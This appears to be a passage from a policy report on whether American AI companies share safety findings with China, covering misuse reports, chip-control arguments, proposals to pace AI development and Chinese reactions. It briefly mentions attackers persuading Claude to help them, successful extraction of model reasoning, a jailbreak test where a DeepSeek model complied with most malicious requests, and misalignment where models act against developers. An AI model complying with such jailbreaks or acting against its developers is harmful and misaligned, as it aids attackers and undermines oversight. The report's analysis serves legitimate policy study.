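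Chinese developers have had other chances to use the reports. In another October 2025 case, Chinese-language users who were writing phishing emails with ChatGPT also looked into automating the work with DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have searched its own service for similar requests, but there is no public evidence that it did. Such a search would have missed requests made to copies of its models on other people's computers.

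### Has either company warned anyone in China?

Neither company is publicly known to have notified a Chinese company or authority about a case. They refer to "industry partners" and "authorities", usually without naming them. Anthropic could have notified a Chinese company in one case, when it found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for pictures and suggested replies. It sent details directly to those developers but did not name them.

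The secretly forwarded requests are a harder test, because Anthropic learned of risks to people who had never chosen to use Claude. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had unknowingly exposed working passwords and other credentials belonging to several Chinese firms. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers, and did not mention warning them itself. Those firms could learn of the danger from the published report only if they recognised themselves in an anonymous description.

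The companies therefore publish these reports with little of the two-way exchange that the Frontier Model Forum calls information sharing. Chinese readers get the findings without offering anything in return, but they cannot ask for the missing details. The accused state can also use the findings to learn which of its operations to abandon.

### Three objections to the reports

Some reports contain too little technical detail for outsiders to check or use. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign has no internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Anthropic did inform victims and partners privately, and the attackers mainly used freely available tools that leave few distinctive traces. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so an organisation that the same group attacked by other means would have received no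 warning and could find little in the report to help it search. In September 2026, Anthropic went further and published indicators for the Russian espionage case and the dating apps.

Attribution also depends on account data that only OpenAI and Anthropic can inspect. Releasing it would expose users' conversations and show attackers how the companies identified them. Outside evidence can partly make up for this. OpenAI found public posts that matched the Takaichi plan, and Microsoft had described part of the Russian campaign two months before Anthropic did. The American agencies' advisory is less independent, since the US government is a party to the dispute and may have relied on the companies' own data. A trusted third party could examine the records confidentially, but neither company has announced such a review of these cases.

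OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in American policy towards China. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June 2026 report treats covert opposition to them as an attack on "a foundation of US technological leadership". Fortune (2026) reported that the accusation against Alibaba had revived discussion of tighter export controls in Washington. Such controls could hold back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's own conduct makes it easier for critics to allege double standards. In February, Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaints about copying beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

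The companies' interest in the outcome does not make their findings false, and they often publish facts that weaken their case or embarrass them. OpenAI reported that the campaigns against Takaichi and American data centres had reached almost nobody. Anthropic admitted that attackers had persuaded Claude to help them and that some attempts to extract its reasoning had succeeded. The companies' interests are more likely to affect which cases they publish and how they describe the stakes. Anthropic called its September cases the most "notable and novel" it had found, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. Nobody outside the company can compare them with the cases it left out.

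## What company leaders say about cooperating and competing with China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety but deny it advanced AI chips. Other company leaders also favor cooperation on some subjects and competition on others. American leaders have said a lot about the pace of AI development, chips and market access, but very little about exchanging safety information.

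### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic states its position most fully in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It starts from the view that democracies should lead in AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove this limit. It also expects armies to put new AI abilities to use within weeks. It argues that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party could have used that model against American infrastructure.

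Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete but too little computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese developers' use of American chips in foreign data centres and deter distillation. It believes these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

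That lead also determines how far Anthropic would slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
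3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei says the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China, so a three-month lead would allow a delay of about three months. Shultz (2026) quotes this limit critically in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and Anthropic hopes to get a lead of that length from tighter controls. His case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on his case for restricting chips.

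Anthropic supports limited cooperation with China on safety. It favours dialogue with Chinese AI experts "when possible" and thinks this will work best while the United States is far ahead. In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, Amodei would go no further than saying that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons.

Anthropic has not publicly offered to exchange safety information with Chinese companies. In its May paper, it asked the US government to help American developers share threat intelligence with one another and with the government, to counter distillation. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share ways of measuring and reducing AI's risks, and that their intelligence agencies work together against misuse. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.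 Until then, China would mostly have to learn from what Anthropic publishes. Amodei wants other companies to adopt published safety methods, and has said this was part of the reason for founding Anthropic.

Anthropic's strictest rule on China restricts market access. In September 2025 it extended its ban on users in China and other restricted regions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by businesses based in those regions. Chhabra said no other frontier AI company had done this. Anyone can still read Anthropic's research, but a safety team at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, cannot test Claude without breaking the rule.

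### Is a Chinese lead the right thing to fear?

Some critics reject Anthropic's starting point. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* questions why repression inside China should make the country a threat to the United States, when Amodei himself expects Chinese people to suffer most from it. Anthropic's May paper partly answers this by saying that the Chinese government already hacks foreign companies and governments, and that other autocrats use surveillance technology that China exports. This is evidence of harm abroad, but it is far from enough to show that China would use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, as Amodei fears.

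In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but wants Amodei to say what kind of lead would be dangerous. A better model doesn't by itself provide the factories, minerals and trained soldiers that a drone force needs. A Chinese model that could break into American weapons systems would be a serious danger, while a slightly higher score on a general test would not.

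Bauschard also describes what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, and the other's response leaves both less safe. Americans may think a large lead in AI makes them safer, but he warns that Beijing could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report that raised the possibility of China acting against Taiwan or disrupting American AI development before the lead became lasting.

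### The case for a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib made a more formal argument against racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. They argue that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the beginning, may reasonably run, but that two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

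Suppose, for illustration, that a government values dominating the other country at 1, a truce at 0 and being dominated at −3. These numbers are invented. If *p* is its chance of winning, racing beats a truce only when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must be more than 75%. A government that dislikes risk would want even better odds. Evenly matched rivals each have about a 50% chance, so with these values a truce is better for both.

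Goldstein and Salib accept that racing makes more sense if each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it might be once AI speeds up its own development. But they argue that the first steps ahead from a tie are then worth the least, and the rival can match them. They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, which would give both countries the most advanced AI at the same time. The proposal is mainly about the pace of AI development and access to it, but both countries would presumably also see the laboratory's safety findings.

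Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from a close race. It argues that companies with a rival just behind them will release models before testing them properly, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It therefore wants to build a lead first. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it reports that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence of weaker safeguards, but they don't show that falling further behind would make Chinese developers more careful.

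The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts this link in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He welcomes Anthropic's wish to work with China on safety but thinks tighter chip controls will undermine that cooperation, especially if features built into chips could one day help verify an agreement. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this harm, but he criticizes Anthropic for not acknowledging it.

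### Do the chip controls work?

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, compared with 12 to 14 months previously, and notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". If the gap is only two to three months, Amodei's rule would currently allow a slowdown of a few months at most.

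Anthropic blames loopholes for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI models. It says Chinese developers stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and it cites Chinese executives who said their main constraint was a shortage of computing power. The narrowing alone doesn't show whether export controls work, because the gap would have narrowed whether the controls were useless or just had loopholes.

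Anthropic has also answered the objection that export controls push China to make its own chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Ding replies that China will have much longer to build an independent chip industry if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, as he expects from the history of electricity and other technologies. Anthropic expects the decisive advances by 2028, so it gives this risk less weight.

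### Would China accept such a deal?

In October, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on pace that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a serious problem for Amodei's third step, because he would ask China to coordinate while the United States kept the chip controls that hold it back. Goldstein and Salib say the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", using trade, to get a deal that binds both countries. This is a tougher approach than their earlier proposal for a joint laboratory.

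Anthropic is not known to have replied to this point. In its May paper, it said that a large lead would give the United States leverage to encourage China to cooperate on AI governance. That might explain why China would negotiate, but not why it would accept a lasting disadvantage.

An agreement would also need verification, which Amodei treats as a major obstacle. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new technology. These auditors would resemble the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step, whom he considers essential for verifying any promise to slow down. The difficulty would be political, since auditors who could detect a hidden training run would also see valuable trade secrets.

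Amodei's language may also make talks harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, but acknowledged that the study did not examine political leaders. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with authoritarian governments.

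### What other American leaders say about pace

By the summer of 2026, support for some international way of controlling AI's pace had spread beyond Anthropic. In June, OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow development later but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

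The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Communicate's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reported that staff from Google, Meta and Microsoft also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message as companies, according to Choussat and Khoja. The signatures of other companies' staff do not commit their employers.

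The core request does not name China, but an international effort would achieve little without China, the second-largest developer of frontier AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded by recommending that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways of verifying them. That would turn a general request about pace into something the two governments could discuss.

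The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three rivals supported Amodei within hours of the publication of his September essay, and Mok (2026) collected their replies in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work, and he connected it with his own proposal for an industry standards body.

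In their short replies, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported pacing in general but did not say whether they accepted Amodei's conditions on China, such as limiting any slowdown to the length of the American lead. They also did not mention exchanging safety information with Chinese companies.

Altman may have had a chance to discuss the subject in person at the September state dinner for Xi. Shultz noted reports that Altman would attend, and was glad that he was going instead of Amodei. It is unclear what Altman said about AI safety there, if anything.

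### What they say about chips and markets

Company leaders use more competitive language about trade. OpenAI has presented its products as "democratic AI", and in March 2025 it proposed that the White House adopt an export policy to spread American AI abroad as an alternative to China's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Both were talking about market access. A company could want to outsell Chinese competitors and still support warning them about a dangerous flaw, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have said whether it would.

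Alexandr Wang used the most warlike language. In January 2025, when he led the data company Scale AI, he ran a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale had a commercial interest in this view because it had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Soon afterwards Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. CAIS drew on the paper to recommend strong export controls and technology to verify where advanced chips are. Wang now leads AI work at Meta, but he made these statements before he joined, so they are weak evidence of Meta's position. It is unclear whether he or Meta has since taken a position on sharing safety information with China.

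### What Chinese companies say

It is also unclear whether any leader of Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot has taken a public position on exchanging safety findings with American companies. If none has, that would not amount to a refusal. Zhipu has signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek has published a risk policy, but neither step shows whether the company would agree to such an exchange.

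The Chinese executives Anthropic cites were talking about chips. One, at a large cloud company, described the effect of supplying American chips to China as "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these remarks to support its case for controls, so they may not represent what Chinese leaders generally say.

On 13 September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his personal blog that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that most online comments in China's technology community supported Liu. As of 18 September, DeepSeek had neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

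Liu was writing about access to AI and did not speak for his company. His post still matters for safety information because engineers would need to trust a rival's warning before acting on it. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists used to believe they shared aims with their American counterparts, and that some now see only hostility to China. State media encourage this view. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply to the May paper, accused Anthropic of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI industry. It argued that a technology company should not do this.

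### Reactions to the incident channel

Anthropic has publicly welcomed the US-China incident channel. Amodei applauded the White House for setting up an "incident reporting hotline" with China and encouraging further cooperation, in a footnote to his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This is his clearest support for sending safety information to China, though governments would send it. He again called for firm export controls in the same essay. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or any Chinese developer has commented on the channel.

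No company is publicly known to have offered to supply it with reports. Some of Anthropic's other proposals could give American officials more information to pass on to Beijing. In June, Amodei called for a legal duty to report serious safety incidents promptly, and the evaluators he wants inside companies would also report incidents. But he did not present either measure as a way to inform Beijing.

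OpenAI published a framework in September for deciding when to disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Shultz criticised the framework's exceptions as too convenient for the company. If an incident fell under an exception, OpenAI might not disclose it to Chinese developers or the channel.
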